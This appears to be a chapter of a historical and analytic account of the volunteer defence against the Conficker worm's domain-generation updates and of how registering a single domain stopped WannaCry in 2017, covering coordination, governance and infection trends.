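A simple calculation shows what the author gained by moving from 250 names to 50,000. Suppose that defenders miss each name with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they miss at least one of n names in a day is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100,000, which would be very good work, this chance is about 0.25 percent for 250 names and about 39 percent for 50,000. Over thirty days, it rises to 7 percent for the shorter list and nearly 100 percent for the longer one.

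But a missed name on the long list exposes fewer machines. Every machine with version A or B tries all 250 names on its list, so a single missed name exposes every one that is switched on. A machine with version C tries 500 names out of 50,000, so only about 1 percent of machines will try any particular name that day. If the defenders miss one name in 100,000, they expose an average of 0.25 percent of machines per day with the short list and 0.5 percent with the long list. The worm's author had made the defenders' task 200 times larger but had only doubled the average exposure, mainly by replacing rare failures that exposed every machine with frequent ones that exposed about 1 percent.

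Even a small failure to block the domains can let an update spread widely if infected machines can pass updates to each other. If one percent of a million infected machines received an update from the worm's author, those 10,000 could pass it to others.

The error rate was also much higher than 1 in 100,000. Between 12 February and 17 March the coalition had to secure about 17,000 names, and it missed at least two, or one in 8,500. At that rate it would have missed about six of version C's names a day, so it could not defend against version C just by working harder at the same method.

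Mistakes are also not independent in practice, because a registry that refuses to help leaves all its names open at once. If the 50,000 names are evenly spread over 110 domain endings, each registry has about 450 of them a day, and a version C machine will try four or five of those. By registering all 450, the worm's author could reach about 99 percent of the machines in a day. Persuading the last few registries was therefore important even when a high percentage of the names was already blocked.

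### 1 April and version E

A delay written into version C helped the defenders a great deal. Its code did not start looking for updates at the new domains until 1 April, and researchers could read that date. Piscitello calls writing the date into the code "not very clever". Porras's team published a first analysis by 8 March, which left more than three weeks to contact registries around the world, many of which had never worked with the coalition. Reading the code so quickly took skill, but the defenders were lucky to have three weeks to act on it. If the long list had been active from the start, the worm's author could have registered names under almost any country's ending before its registry had heard of the problem.

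Accounts differ on how complete the blocking was. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) says that the registries' cooperation covered all 110 endings on 1 April. The Rendon Group writes that the vast majority of the country registries cooperated, but that a few said the requested measures would break their own countries' rules. Piscitello adds that some would not block names without a court order. The Rendon Group nevertheless reports that defenders had secured every name for 1 April, which is possible because they could also register names in the ordinary way. Leder and Werner saw a single registrant take all the free names under four endings and point them at a sinkhole.

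InternetNews.com's *Conficker*, published shortly before the deadline, reported that Afilias, one of the registry companies, had already blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to exceed a million within the year. To avoid a repeat of the March slips, the coalition set up automatic checks that raised an alarm if a name was not secure before its date came up.

On 1 April the infected machines checked for new instructions, as programmed, but received none. *Conficker's Big Day Passes Quietly, but Was It Really a Bust?* (Prince, 2009) cites a Vietnamese security centre's count of 1.1 million infected PCs that had checked in. Newspapers and television had warned of a catastrophe. The coalition had thought one unlikely, because the worm's author could strike on any later day and had no reason to choose the day when everybody was watching.

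The update came by the other route six days later, on 7 April, when the peer-to-peer network began delivering version E to machines with version C. Version E installed Waledac, which sends spam, and a fake antivirus product designed to frighten people into paying for it. On 3 May version E deleted itself and left version C in place. The Rendon Group thinks the author had probably rented the machines to another criminal group for a month.

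Blocking domains could not stop updates through the peer-to-peer network. Porras and colleagues wrote in September that defenders still had no comparable way to hinder them.

### Whether the defence held or the author held back

Nobody knows exactly how many machines Conficker infected. By March 2009 Porras's team had seen 4.7 million addresses with version A and 6.7 million with version B, but, as with Code Red, some computers were counted more than once. The team estimated that fewer than one million machines with version A and three million with version B were active. The press printed much larger numbers, and an estimate from the security firm F-Secure reached 15 million. One method behind the high figures relied on each machine's own count of how many others it had infected. Porras and colleagues found that this count also went up when a machine attacked one that already had the worm.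 Adding up the counts for just seven countries gave more than 27 million infections. Later estimates were still high. Piscitello cites about seven million infected systems in October 2009, and Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the coalition's documents, gives three million as a cautious minimum.

There is good evidence that blocking the domains of versions A and B worked. Conficker's author plainly wanted to use those domains in March, because machines upgraded through the ones the defenders missed on the days they were open. Somebody must have been checking the list and registering whatever was left. An author who was indifferent to the blocking would also have had little reason to write version C. The defenders are not known to have missed any domains after 17 March, and the Rendon Group found no sign that versions A and B received anything further.

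The argument that Conficker's author chose not to do more with the worm rests mostly on what happened after April. The author could still send commands through the peer-to-peer network, and more than a million addresses showed signs of version C in April. This was a larger group of infected machines than Code Red's, and the author is known to have used it once, for spam and fake antivirus software.

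The worm's author could also have tried to recover the millions of machines that the defenders had cut off. Leder and Werner found that when another infected machine attacked a version B machine, the version B machine would download the attacker's copy of the worm and, if the signature was valid, update itself. The author could have sent version C machines an update that made them attack version B machines in this way, without registering any domains. It is uncertain whether this would have worked on a large scale, since firewalls would have stopped some of the attacks.

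Several people whom the Rendon Group interviewed thought that if Conficker's author had been determined, he or she would have found a gap in the blocking. The report remarks that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". It suggests that the publicity may have frightened the author off, or that the author may have been waiting for a customer, testing the defenders, or distracting them from other, more profitable botnets. Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations. If the publicity was the reason, the coalition deserves some credit for the author's restraint too, although it had not planned to scare the author off.

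The defenders therefore kept the worm's author from using the domains to command most of the machines with versions A and B, despite the author's attempts to do so. After 7 April they could not stop the author from commanding the machines with version C, and those machines launched no serious attack because the author chose not to order one. They were the smaller part of the botnet only because the defenders had made so few mistakes in March.

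Blocking also left the worm on the machines. Version C fell to between 300,000 and 400,000 addresses by December 2009, while infections with versions A and B levelled off in the millions. In the 2011 slides *Conficker Sinkhole*, Zeigast wrote, "We're not winning, but we haven't lost." The worm's author still had the signing key, so each day's list of domain names was another chance to send code to the infected machines. The registries had to keep blocking names for as long as those machines remained infected, but nearly all the country registries had agreed to do so only until the end of 2009.

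## The Conficker Working Group: how a volunteer coalition formed, worked and tired

The people who blocked Conficker's domain names came from competing companies, universities and nonprofits. They had no common employer or budget, and no law or contract obliged them to help. Two accounts describe how they organised themselves, and insiders contributed to both. The Rendon Group wrote one for the US Department of Homeland Security, after interviewing 15 members and letting them correct the draft. Piscitello, who wrote the other, worked for ICANN, which took part in the effort. Both accounts describe failures openly, but omit the views of registries that refused to help and of people whose websites the group shut down.

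### A mailing list and a conference

In January 2009 the defence against Conficker depended largely on Support Intelligence, the small firm that was registering 500 domain names a day. Microsoft, Symantec, Kaspersky and the registrar eNom had begun to contribute to its fees. On 28 January a researcher at the firm asked ICANN to help it get relief or reimbursement from the registries. The same day, Shadowserver set up a mailing list for people working on the worm. It had few members, and nearly everyone on it knew everyone else.

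Other people were making similar requests, not always aware of one another. T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar, which ran .biz, to block the worm's .biz domain names. Staff at CERT, the team that DARPA had set up after the Morris worm, also asked Neustar for help. Neustar decided that one small firm could not manage alone for long and took the matter to ICANN.

ICANN normally charges a mandatory fee for each domain registration. Joffe asked it to waive the fee for Conficker's domains, which ICANN said it had never been asked to do before. It agreed, and later waived the fees for all the worm's domains. Most of the registrars involved did not charge either. FireEye's defence against Srizbi had collapsed after two weeks for lack of money, so the waiver removed the most predictable cause of failure. Registries still had to pay their own staff to process the lists of domains.

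A conference on threats to the domain name system took place in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February. Its organisers had not planned it around Conficker, but nearly everyone needed for a decision was there. Verisign, Neustar and Afilias together managed all five domain endings that version A used. ICANN had sent its senior managers and its general counsel, who could discuss changing the registries' contractual duties on the spot. Microsoft, Shadowserver, Georgia Tech and the FBI also attended. Piscitello describes the division of labour that came out of the meeting, in which researchers would compute each day's names, registries would block them, and ICANN would approach the country registries. ICANN's managers agreed to consider treating the worm as a special case, so that the blocking could continue until 1 April. Version C, which had the same date written into it, had not yet appeared.

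Version B also used .cn, China's top-level domain, whose registry had close ties to the government. Members expected its cooperation to be hard to get and prepared their request carefully. The registry agreed soon after a public holiday ended, and blocked the names easily. Some analysts told The Rendon Group that the registry also took over domains that already had owners, without first checking who the owners were. Few other countries could have done that without protests.

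### How much of this was luck

The Atlanta conference was lucky timing, but without it the same people would probably have made the same agreement days or weeks later, with more argument about contracts. Campana had already reached Joffe, the mailing list already existed, and there were only three companies to telephone.

The defenders had a bigger piece of luck before the conference. Version A began looking for its daily domains on 26 November, ten weeks before the Atlanta meeting, and for much of that time the blocking was patchy at best. The worm's author could have used any unblocked domain to upgrade the infected machines, but apparently never did.

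The skill and trust behind the Conficker effort had taken years to build. According to Schmidt's *Secrecy vs. Openness*, a thesis on how experts respond to internet attacks, Microsoft had hosted meetings of an International Botnet Task Force since 2004, at first to train police officers. On the day of one meeting, Microsoft released the patch for the flaw that Conficker would exploit and asked the nearly 200 experts there to watch for trouble. Many of the experts also belonged to private mailing lists whose managers vetted each new member. One interviewee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the people in the Conficker effort also fought other malware.

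The US government also funded the research at SRI, which published its analysis of versions A and B on 4 February, the second day of the Atlanta conference. Nobody from SRI belonged to the group yet, but members passed the analysis around. Schmidt reports that several people at research institutes and antivirus firms had worked out the domain algorithm by Christmas, so reading the code was never likely to take six months. Interviewees said a delay that long would have made the defence far too late.

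Mueller, Schmidt and Kuerbis (2013), in *Internet and Networked Governance*, put more weight on chance. They write that the group's membership depended on who "happened to know, get introduced to, or run into each other". Chance did determine which individuals joined, but the community was large enough to supply others. Nobody had planned how to pay for the work, divide it, or decide when it was over, and those gaps caused most of the later trouble.

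### Three hundred volunteers

At first, several organisations ran their own sinkholes, and each saw only part of the botnet. In early February the group agreed to pool the data at Georgia Tech, which offered storage and bandwidth and diverted resources from other security projects. Members wanted a neutral site because many of them were competitors. A list of infected computers is valuable to a firm that sells cleaning services and to a criminal looking for machines with no working defences. Some companies set limits on how others could use their data.

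China kept its own sinkhole data, and members disagreed about whether to exchange records with it. Mueller and colleagues explain that someone who only wants to clean computers will share addresses as widely as possible, but that a list of infected machines also shows which organisations have been broken into and how to break into them again. Such a list would interest an intelligence service. Some of the experts had contracts that forbade them to share this information.

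The daily routine was dull. Members generated the lists of domain names, sent them to the registries, checked that each name due that day was secure, and looked into any that already had an owner. Many did this at night and at weekends.

The group grew much larger because of version C, which used domain names with 110 different endings. ICANN had to contact more than 100 country registries, which it had never tried to do in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong or led to people who had no authority to act. The group wrote the registries a briefing, called the "go pack", that explained the threat and what each registry should do. Some registries already worked regularly with security researchers, while others hardly ever had. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it.

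In mid-March the group split into subgroups for analysing the malware, registering domains, managing sinkhole data and dealing with the press. By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list. The group could no longer make decisions there, and some suspected that the worm's author was reading it. A core of about a dozen people, largely self-selected, made the main decisions by consensus. Campana led the core informally at first, because the flaw was in Microsoft's software, and Joffe took over later, but neither could give orders.

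Nearly all the interviewees approved of the subgroups and wished they had set them up earlier. But the subgroups did not have to report to anyone, and even some of the leaders lost track of the effort as a whole.

Publicity caused more friction than the technical work. Members had agreed to announce the group together on 12 February so that no single company would get the credit. Six days before the planned announcement, an article reported that two firms planned to register the domains, and some members accused others of claiming everyone's work as their own. Later, some asked why they could not talk to reporters when colleagues were briefing paying clients.

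### Where it broke down

The group's worst failure was cleaning so few machines. Interviewees called remediation an "absolute failure" and said that they had "barely even touched" it. This was partly because the worm switched off automatic updates and blocked security companies' websites, which made it hard for infected computers to get removal tools. Hospitals removed the worm from medical equipment and then reinfected it with USB drives. Joffe told The Register (*Conficker's 6m strong botnet confounds security probes*, 2010) that many companies' infections vanished for a few days or weeks and then returned, probably because staff had restored the machines from infected backups.

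The group was late to start cleaning up infected computers. In February some members believed they only had to hold the worm back until Microsoft and the antivirus companies had delivered their tools to everyone. The group formed a remediation subgroup only after 1 April, and its members approached internet providers mostly through personal acquaintances. A security firm could charge a provider for cleaning its customers' computers, but nobody would pay a firm to clean up the internet as a whole. One interviewee thought the group should never have taken on the cleanup because it could not succeed, while others wished the group had been more thorough.

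Leaders could not assign work either. One member called the group "a coalition of the willing" and said that people would have quit if anyone had tried to force them. Another said that short, well-defined tasks got done, but anything that took more than a few days tended to get lost. As a result, nobody had the job of rechecking the lists, and the group missed some domains in March.

The group also left out people who could have helped but whom no member knew. One researcher joined more than a month after the group's launch because "nobody invited us". The US government's own emergency team, US-CERT, was not on the list until mid-March. The group had reasons to be careful, since a leak could have revealed to the worm's author which domains were still open. But it vetted people through personal connections, which many of the providers with infected customers lacked. Some members pointed out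 that the defenders could not choose who got infected and would sooner or later have to share information with strangers.

The work had no end, and this wore members down most. They discussed an "endgame" on a conference call as early as February but did not agree on one. When interviewers asked what advice members would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer fight. Nobody began one task connected with the worm's encryption because it would have taken at least six months, and nobody expected the group to last that long. Mueller and colleagues suggest that volunteers are badly suited to repetitive work, such as checking a list of domains again and again, because many of them join to enjoy solving new technical problems.

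The effort also drew experts away from other threats. Asked whether the community could have handled two worms like Conficker at once, one interviewee thought it would have found a way, while another thought it had no chance. A third said the community had already faced this problem, and that Zeus, a botnet used to steal from bank accounts, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

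### What the government did

The US government contributed little to the group's work. It had paid for SRI's research, an FBI agent attended the Atlanta meeting, and Piscitello lists the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department among those who monitored the worm before the group existed. But these contributions came from individuals or earlier budgets, and no agency took on any of the daily work. One member's summary of the government's part, "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", is too harsh, though Mueller and colleagues judge the role of police, intelligence services, armed forces and even national response teams to have been negligible.

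Members communicated with the government through friends. Several researchers separately told their contacts at the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies what was going on, so different offices may have heard different things. Police agencies from several countries later put representatives on the mailing lists, but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally. Most members who commented on the subject said they gave the government information and got none back.

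Some researchers found their work copied word for word into classified briefings without credit. This offended them, and it was also risky, because if a hurried first analysis circulates without its author's name, someone may later mistake the copy for independent confirmation of the original.

In May 2009 President Obama cited the "disorganized response to Conficker" as a reason to reform federal cybersecurity. Members of the group took this as criticism of the agencies, not of themselves, but disagreed about what the agencies should have done. Some wanted money and better communication. Others thought that private firms were more capable and that putting the American government in charge would have made it harder to win cooperation abroad. The Chinese registry's consent somewhat supports the point about cooperation.

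Only a state could arrest the worm's author, and everyone who raised the subject wanted more from law enforcement. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward, but Cluley wrote in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever collected it. In 2011 police arrested several people over the fake antivirus software that version E had installed, which had brought in $72 million, but the arrests did not lead to the worm's author being publicly identified.

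### By what authority?

The group usually reserved domain names that nobody owned, strings of random letters that hardly anyone but the worm's author would want. This made some work for the registries but took nothing from anybody else. If a name already had an owner and members could not verify that the website was legitimate, the registrar or registry shut it down, and no court or regulator reviewed the decision. Members also surprisingly often came across sites that were spreading malware unrelated to Conficker, and these were shut down too.

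The best argument for acting this way was speed. The worm tried new domain names every day, so a court order that took even one day could come too late. The harm also seems to have been small. The Rendon Group found only a handful of complaints from legitimate owners, whose sites the working group promptly restored. The volunteers had also not taken over a public authority's job. As Mueller and colleagues point out, Western governments had chosen years before to leave most of this infrastructure to private companies, and in this case the companies' shared interest in a working internet produced a public good.

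There are good replies to each of these points. The people who made the decisions also supplied the evidence that they made few mistakes, and that evidence would miss a website owner in another country who did not know whom to complain to. Owners had no right to a hearing and had to look legitimate to strangers working quickly. The response team was almost entirely based in the United States, and Mueller and colleagues considered it closer to a "US-based club" than to a neutral community of experts. A foreign registry that insisted on a court order before touching a customer's domain was therefore not simply being obstructive.

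The argument that the group had to act too quickly for outside review also weakened over time. The group was soon registering names months ahead, so a judge could have looked at a whole quarter's list at once, including the names that already had owners. There was no time to arrange this in dozens of countries in February and March, but by the summer the group could have sought an outside review of at least the names with owners without leaving any domain open.

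ICANN formalized part of the process through its Expedited Registry Security Request. A registry for a generic ending such as .com can use it to report a threat and ask ICANN to release it from a particular contractual duty while it responds. The procedure deals with the registry's duties to ICANN, but gives the owner of a blocked domain no new way to object. An unnamed security expert told Piscitello that people allow some leeway the first time somebody breaks the rules, but that a single mistake the second time would attract far more attention.

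The group discussed unusual ways of delivering the patch but did not clean people's computers without their consent. Joffe complained in a Canadian newspaper in October 2009 that laws against running programs on other people's computers also prevented scientists from releasing the equivalent of a vaccine. Welchia had shown one danger of releasing such a program. Mueller and colleagues add a diplomatic danger, since many of the infected machines were in countries such as Brazil, Russia, India and China, and some belonged to governments that might have regarded an uninvited repair as an attack.

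### A permanent body or three employees

None of the people The Rendon Group interviewed wanted a permanent organisation to manage every threat. They argued that the next emergency would need different people. The registries, for example, were indispensable against Conficker but would be irrelevant to a worm that used no domains. The interviewees also valued competition between research teams, and feared that a formal hierarchy would let one company overrule its rivals.

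They did want shared tools and a little paid help. The tools would include mailing lists, a chat room, a wiki and a trusted place to store data, all ready before the next outbreak. The core members recommended a staff of two or three to keep track of tasks and priorities. Individual interviewees described a similar staff, typically a project manager, some administrative support and one or two technicians, and none asked for more than five people. They disagreed about whether industry or government should pay.

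These views are largely compatible. The expertise needed varies with the threat, but somebody always has to check the list, update the telephone numbers and notice when a volunteer has stopped answering. The March mistakes were clerical, and an employee assigned to check the next day's names might well have caught them, although some interviewees thought errors would have happened anyway. Three salaries would have been a small expense for a group with 300 people on its mailing list.

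A small staff could not have solved every problem, such as getting the owners of millions of computers to install a patch, or finding a second set of experts if another worm had appeared in March 2009. Piscitello worried about having too few experts for a second worm, and described an ICANN proposal for a permanent coordination centre for the domain name system, a "DNS-CERT". He did not think that formal bodies should replace volunteers, because some registries would refuse to cooperate with any organisation and some capable people cannot join an official one for legal, political or personal reasons.

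### What became of the group and the worm

The group kept working after most of its members had lost enthusiasm. In August 2010 Joffe told The Register that the core members still met every fortnight and were helping hospitals, many of which had suffered serious infections that year. The Conficker group had also been the model for a similar group against a botnet called Mariposa. The Mariposa group disbanded when its work was complete, after the botnet's takedown and the arrest of three suspects in Spain, but the Conficker group never reached a comparable end point.

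By then the blocking had begun to break down. Some country registries had already said in 2009 that they would stop blocking version C's names, after the work had taken up a lot of staff time. Joffe said in 2010 that a number of registries no longer cooperated, and he warned that criminals could now register the worm's domains. They could not command the infected machines without the author's key, but they could collect the addresses of computers with no updates and no antivirus protection and attack them by other means.

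Joffe put the number of infected machines at about six million. A year later, a member of the group estimated in SecurityWeek's *Two Years After the Conficker Worm, Are We Still At Risk?* that four million addresses represented about two million computers with versions A or B, and that version C was dead or dying. The two figures probably differ more because of how machines were counted than because any were cleaned, since six million was also roughly the number of addresses seen in late 2009.

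*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) provides the best measurements, based on sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. It counts the different addresses that appeared in an average hour, to limit double counting, and compares the trends in 62 countries. The worm kept spreading after its author was cut off, and infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the blocking began.

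After the peak, the number of infected machines in each country fell by a roughly constant percentage, which gives the equation

bots(t) = H·e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009 a week, or 37 percent a year. At that rate it takes ln 2/0.009 ≈ 77 weeks, about a year and a half, to halve the number of infections, and almost five years to remove 90 percent of them. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years. In many countries people were replacing old versions of Windows faster than Conficker was disappearing, so its victims were slower than the average user to buy a new computer or upgrade an old one.

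Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had meanwhile organised the cleanup that the Conficker group lacked, setting up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker infections did not fall detectably faster in countries with a centre than in those without (p = 0.54). Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that they had passed the Conficker data on to providers. The providers may have ignored it because the blocking had succeeded and the botnet no longer had an active operator, which made cleaning seem less urgent. Wealthier countries with better-developed technology and less pirated software had far fewer infections at the peak, whatever their governments did about botnets.

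Ignoring the leftover infections was a mistake, because a machine that still had Conficker was open to other malware. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a much more dangerous botnet at the time, also appeared in the Conficker records. Shared and changing addresses may have inflated that figure, and comparing the records day by day gave 6 percent. In 2017 the security firm Trend Micro was still finding Conficker on old, unpatched systems (CyberScoop, 2017).

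Permanent organisations now do some of the work that the volunteers improvised. Shadowserver runs sinkholes, notifies victims daily, and has its own registrar for quarantining malicious domains. Governments have also become more active. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* includes a US Justice Department announcement from March 2026 of a court-authorised operation against the control servers of four botnets. In another operation, against the peer-to-peer botnet Sality, the security firm CrowdStrike worked with the FBI and the Justice Department to cut off the operator. Shadowserver helped internet providers and national response teams find the infected machines and warn their owners.

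## 12 May 2017: how registering one domain stopped WannaCry

Conficker's defenders had to secure hundreds of domain names every day. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom for them, checked a single name and did its damage only if it got no response. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, registered that name on 12 May 2017, a few hours after the worm appeared, without yet knowing what it was for.

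### The flaw, the patch and the leak

WannaCry spread through port 445 and the Windows file-sharing service, as Conficker had, but it exploited a different flaw. According to Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, the US government, most likely the National Security Agency (NSA), discovered that flaw sometime before 2014. The NSA's director said the government told software makers about 91 percent of the flaws it found. It kept this one for its own use, along with EternalBlue, an attack program that exploited it.

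A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* relays a Washington Post report that the NSA learned of the theft and privately warned Microsoft. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) dates the resulting patch to 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the attack code a month later, and WannaCry appeared a month after that. Owners of current Windows versions had two months to install the patch, but the officials who warned Microsoft never told the public how serious the flaw was.

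### From the first query to the test

The first sign of the worm in Cisco's records was a request for its domain name at 07:24 UTC (8:24 a.m. in Britain), according to Lee, Mercer and colleagues at Talos, the company's security research group. By early afternoon, the worm had disrupted hospitals across England.

Hutchins worked for the security firm Kryptos Logic and blogged as MalwareTech. The day after the outbreak, he published an hour-by-hour account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). He was supposed to be on holiday that week. At about 10 a.m. on the day of the outbreak, he checked a British platform where security staff share warnings, saw nothing unusual, and later went out to lunch.

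When Hutchins got home at about 2:30 p.m., the platform was full of posts about hospitals. Ransomware in a single hospital would not have been unusual, but so many at once suggested to him that this malware was spreading by some means other than staff opening bad emails. A fellow researcher known as Kafeine helped him get a sample. He ran it on a test machine, saw it contact an unregistered domain, and bought the domain. It cost him £8.50, according to TechCentral. *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (Neino, 2017) puts the discovery of the domain at about 10 a.m. Eastern time (3 p.m. in Britain), some six and a half hours after the first request.

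Buying the domain was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand like it over the previous year. He usually pointed each domain at a sinkhole and then studied the malware's code for a weakness that would let him stop it.

While Hutchins waited for the new domain to become reachable everywhere, he ran the sample again. It encrypted his dummy files and then began contacting random addresses on port 445, which made him suspect that it used the leaked code. Seconds after the domain went live, an analyst at Talos asked for the sample, and Hutchins sent it. The analyst could not get it to do anything. Neither of them understood why, and Hutchins had no time to find out because the sinkhole servers were close to their limit. A very large botnet that the firm had taken over the week before was using up the bandwidth.

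At about 6:23 p.m. Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to other domains, as Conficker did. Five minutes later the employee reported that registering the domain had triggered the encryption, which would mean they had locked everyone's files themselves. Hutchins contacted Kafeine, who sent him a new post by Darien Huss, a research engineer at the security firm Proofpoint. Huss, who was in Michigan, had read the code and concluded that the worm no longer ran because somebody had registered the domain.

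Hutchins ran the sample on a test machine and nothing happened. He then changed a setting so that the machine could not reach the domain, ran the same sample again, and watched it encrypt the files. Only the connection to the domain differed between the two runs, so the connection had stopped the worm. By then the domain had been protecting computers for roughly three hours without anyone at Kryptos Logic knowing.

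Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) rejects the popular story of an accidental hero and says the registration was "no accident", since finding such domains was Hutchins's job. Neino told Congress in June that the team had spotted what looked like an anti-detection mechanism in the code and then registered its domain. Hutchins's own account is more believable, because he wrote it within a day and it includes hours of confusion that he had no reason to invent. He registered the domain deliberately, without knowing that this would stop the worm.

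### What the program checked, and why

When WannaCry started on a new machine, it did the following:

1. It tried to open a web page at one fixed address, a long string of random-looking letters ending in .com.
2. If a server answered, the program quit.
3. If no server answered, it installed itself, attacked other machines and encrypted the files on this one.

This check is easy to read backwards, as Hutchins's employee apparently did, because programs usually continue when a connection works and stop when it fails. Huss's screenshot did not show what the rest of the program did with the result, so Hutchins himself could not tell from it which way the check worked.

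In the third step, one part of the worm attacked every address on the local network while another attacked random addresses on the internet. EternalBlue did not work every time, so the worm tried each address up to five times. Once in, it planted a backdoor called DoublePulsar and used it to install a copy of itself. The ransom was $300, rising to $600 for victims who delayed paying.

The worm also checked the computer for a particular registry key, an entry in the Windows settings, and did not run if it found it. The SANS Internet Storm Center mentions a tool that helped administrators set the key. Like the "sh" directory that blocked the Morris worm, the key protected only the machine it was set on, while the domain worked for all machines at once.

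Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it contained the domain check. It could have been a deliberate off switch, which the group could trigger by registering the domain if the worm got out of control. Hutchins thought it was more likely a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that imitates a real computer. Some sandboxes answer every web request, even for domains that do not exist, so that the program behaves as if it were online. A program can detect such a sandbox by contacting a domain that its author knows is unregistered. If it gets an answer, it is probably in a sandbox, so it quits before the researcher can see what it does.

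Hutchins knew of malware with a better sandbox check. Necurs looks up five random domains and quits if all five lead to the same address. Because the names are random, nobody can trigger that check by registering a domain. Every copy of WannaCry checked the same domain, so when Hutchins registered it, the copies that could reach it quit as though they were in a sandbox.

Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) finds neither explanation satisfactory, because malware authors know that researchers quickly register such domains, and there are much better ways to detect a sandbox or to build an off switch that only its owner can use. Conficker's author, for example, had made infected machines ignore any program without a valid signature. This is fair criticism, but it shows only that the design was bad for either purpose. The sandbox explanation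 requires a smaller mistake, because a check that uses one unregistered name works well until somebody registers it, whereas an off switch that any stranger can buy for a few pounds is of little use to its owner from the start. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security firm Sophos, also considers the sandbox explanation more likely.

### What the registration did not do

The effect of the live domain depended on the state of each machine.

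| Machine | Effect of the live domain |
|---|---|
| Already encrypted | Files stayed locked. The worm kept attacking others until the machine restarted or 24 hours had passed. |
| Unpatched, able to reach the domain | The worm still broke in, but then quit. |
| Unpatched, unable to reach the domain | None. The worm spread and encrypted files as before. |
| Attacked by a version without the check | None. |

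In the growth model, machines infected before 3 p.m. kept finding new victims, but most of those victims no longer attacked anyone else, so the outbreak stopped compounding. This fits Talos's records, in which requests for the domain peaked nearly ten hours after the first request, or about three hours after Hutchins bought the domain.

The domain did not protect every network. Kryptos Logic notes that some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked it for a time, presumably because they thought a domain used by malware must be dangerous. Blocking such domains is normally good practice, but here it put machines at greater risk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped make sure that people did not mistake the sinkhole for criminals' equipment. WannaCry's check also did not account for proxies, the intermediary servers through which many companies route their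 web traffic, so the domain did not protect networks that could reach the web only through one, as the security vendor Adaptive Security points out.

Registering the domain also hid infections from the people who should have been fixing them, because a copy of WannaCry that reached the domain quit without showing a ransom note or any other visible sign. Kryptos Logic describes an organisation that had no infections in the first three days and one on 18 May. By 25 May the organisation had sent close to 150,000 requests to the domain, from what the firm thought were at least 15,000 machines. In June, a hospital on the US east coast sent about 275,000 requests in two days, and Neino told Congress that the hospital probably still didn't know it was infected. All of these machines remained vulnerable to any other worm that used the same flaw.

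### New versions

Hutchins immediately warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Altered versions appeared within two days. On Sunday 14 May a researcher caught one on a bait computer and passed it to Matthieu Suiche, a security researcher who writes as msuiche. This version used a slightly different domain, and *WannaCry* (msuiche, 2017) says that finding it in the code took less than a minute. Suiche registered the domain and, with Hutchins and a colleague, pointed it at a sinkhole, which soon received connections from about 10,000 machines in 76 countries. On 15 May Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the firm had registered another new domain, which was receiving one connection a second.

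Kryptos Logic played down these versions, saying they hardly spread because researchers took the new domains so quickly and many organisations had already tightened their defences. Ten thousand machines is not negligible, but it is small compared with the original outbreak. *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (MalwareTech, 2017) reports 416,989 connections to the first domain by 19 May, excluding visits from web browsers.

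Kryptos Logic guessed that the new versions still had a check because somebody with basic skills had edited the finished program and replaced one name with another, perhaps wanting researchers to find it. A more serious change was a version that used a name ending in .test. Nobody can register such a name, so the method that had worked three times could not stop this version. eSecurity Planet's *WannaCry Ransomware Lives On Despite Kill Switch, Microsoft Patches* quotes a researcher at the security firm Cyphort who saw this as a smarter way to detect a sandbox. If the original authors had wanted a sandbox check, a .test name would have given them one that nobody could trigger by registering the domain.

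Somebody also produced a version with no working check. It appeared on 14 May on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files. Suiche found that it could spread but could not encrypt anything, because the archive containing the ransomware was corrupt. He thought this was probably a mistake that the attackers would soon correct.

As far as anyone has found, they never did so on a large scale. Mackenzie examined 5.1 million attempts to infect Sophos customers in the last three months of 2018. The attempts involved 12,481 different files, and only 40 involved the original WannaCry. Sophos obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for almost 98 percent of the attempts. All 2,725 bypassed the domain check and had a corrupt archive. The most common was the file that Suiche had analysed on 14 May 2017.

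The broken versions also protected machines from the dangerous one, because WannaCry skips a machine that already has a copy. Mackenzie compares this to a vaccine but warns against relying on it, because a machine that can catch the broken worm has probably gone years without patches. The worm is still around, and MalwareTech (2026) says in *Machine Speed is a lie* that anyone who puts a server on the internet and listens on the usual ports will see its attempted infections.

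### Keeping the domain online

Conficker's defenders could block a domain and leave it empty, because they only needed to keep the worm's author from using it. WannaCry's domain needed a working server that answered every infected machine. An outage at an ordinary sinkhole only interrupts data collection, but if this server had failed, new copies of the worm would have received no reply and started encrypting files again, restarting the outbreak.

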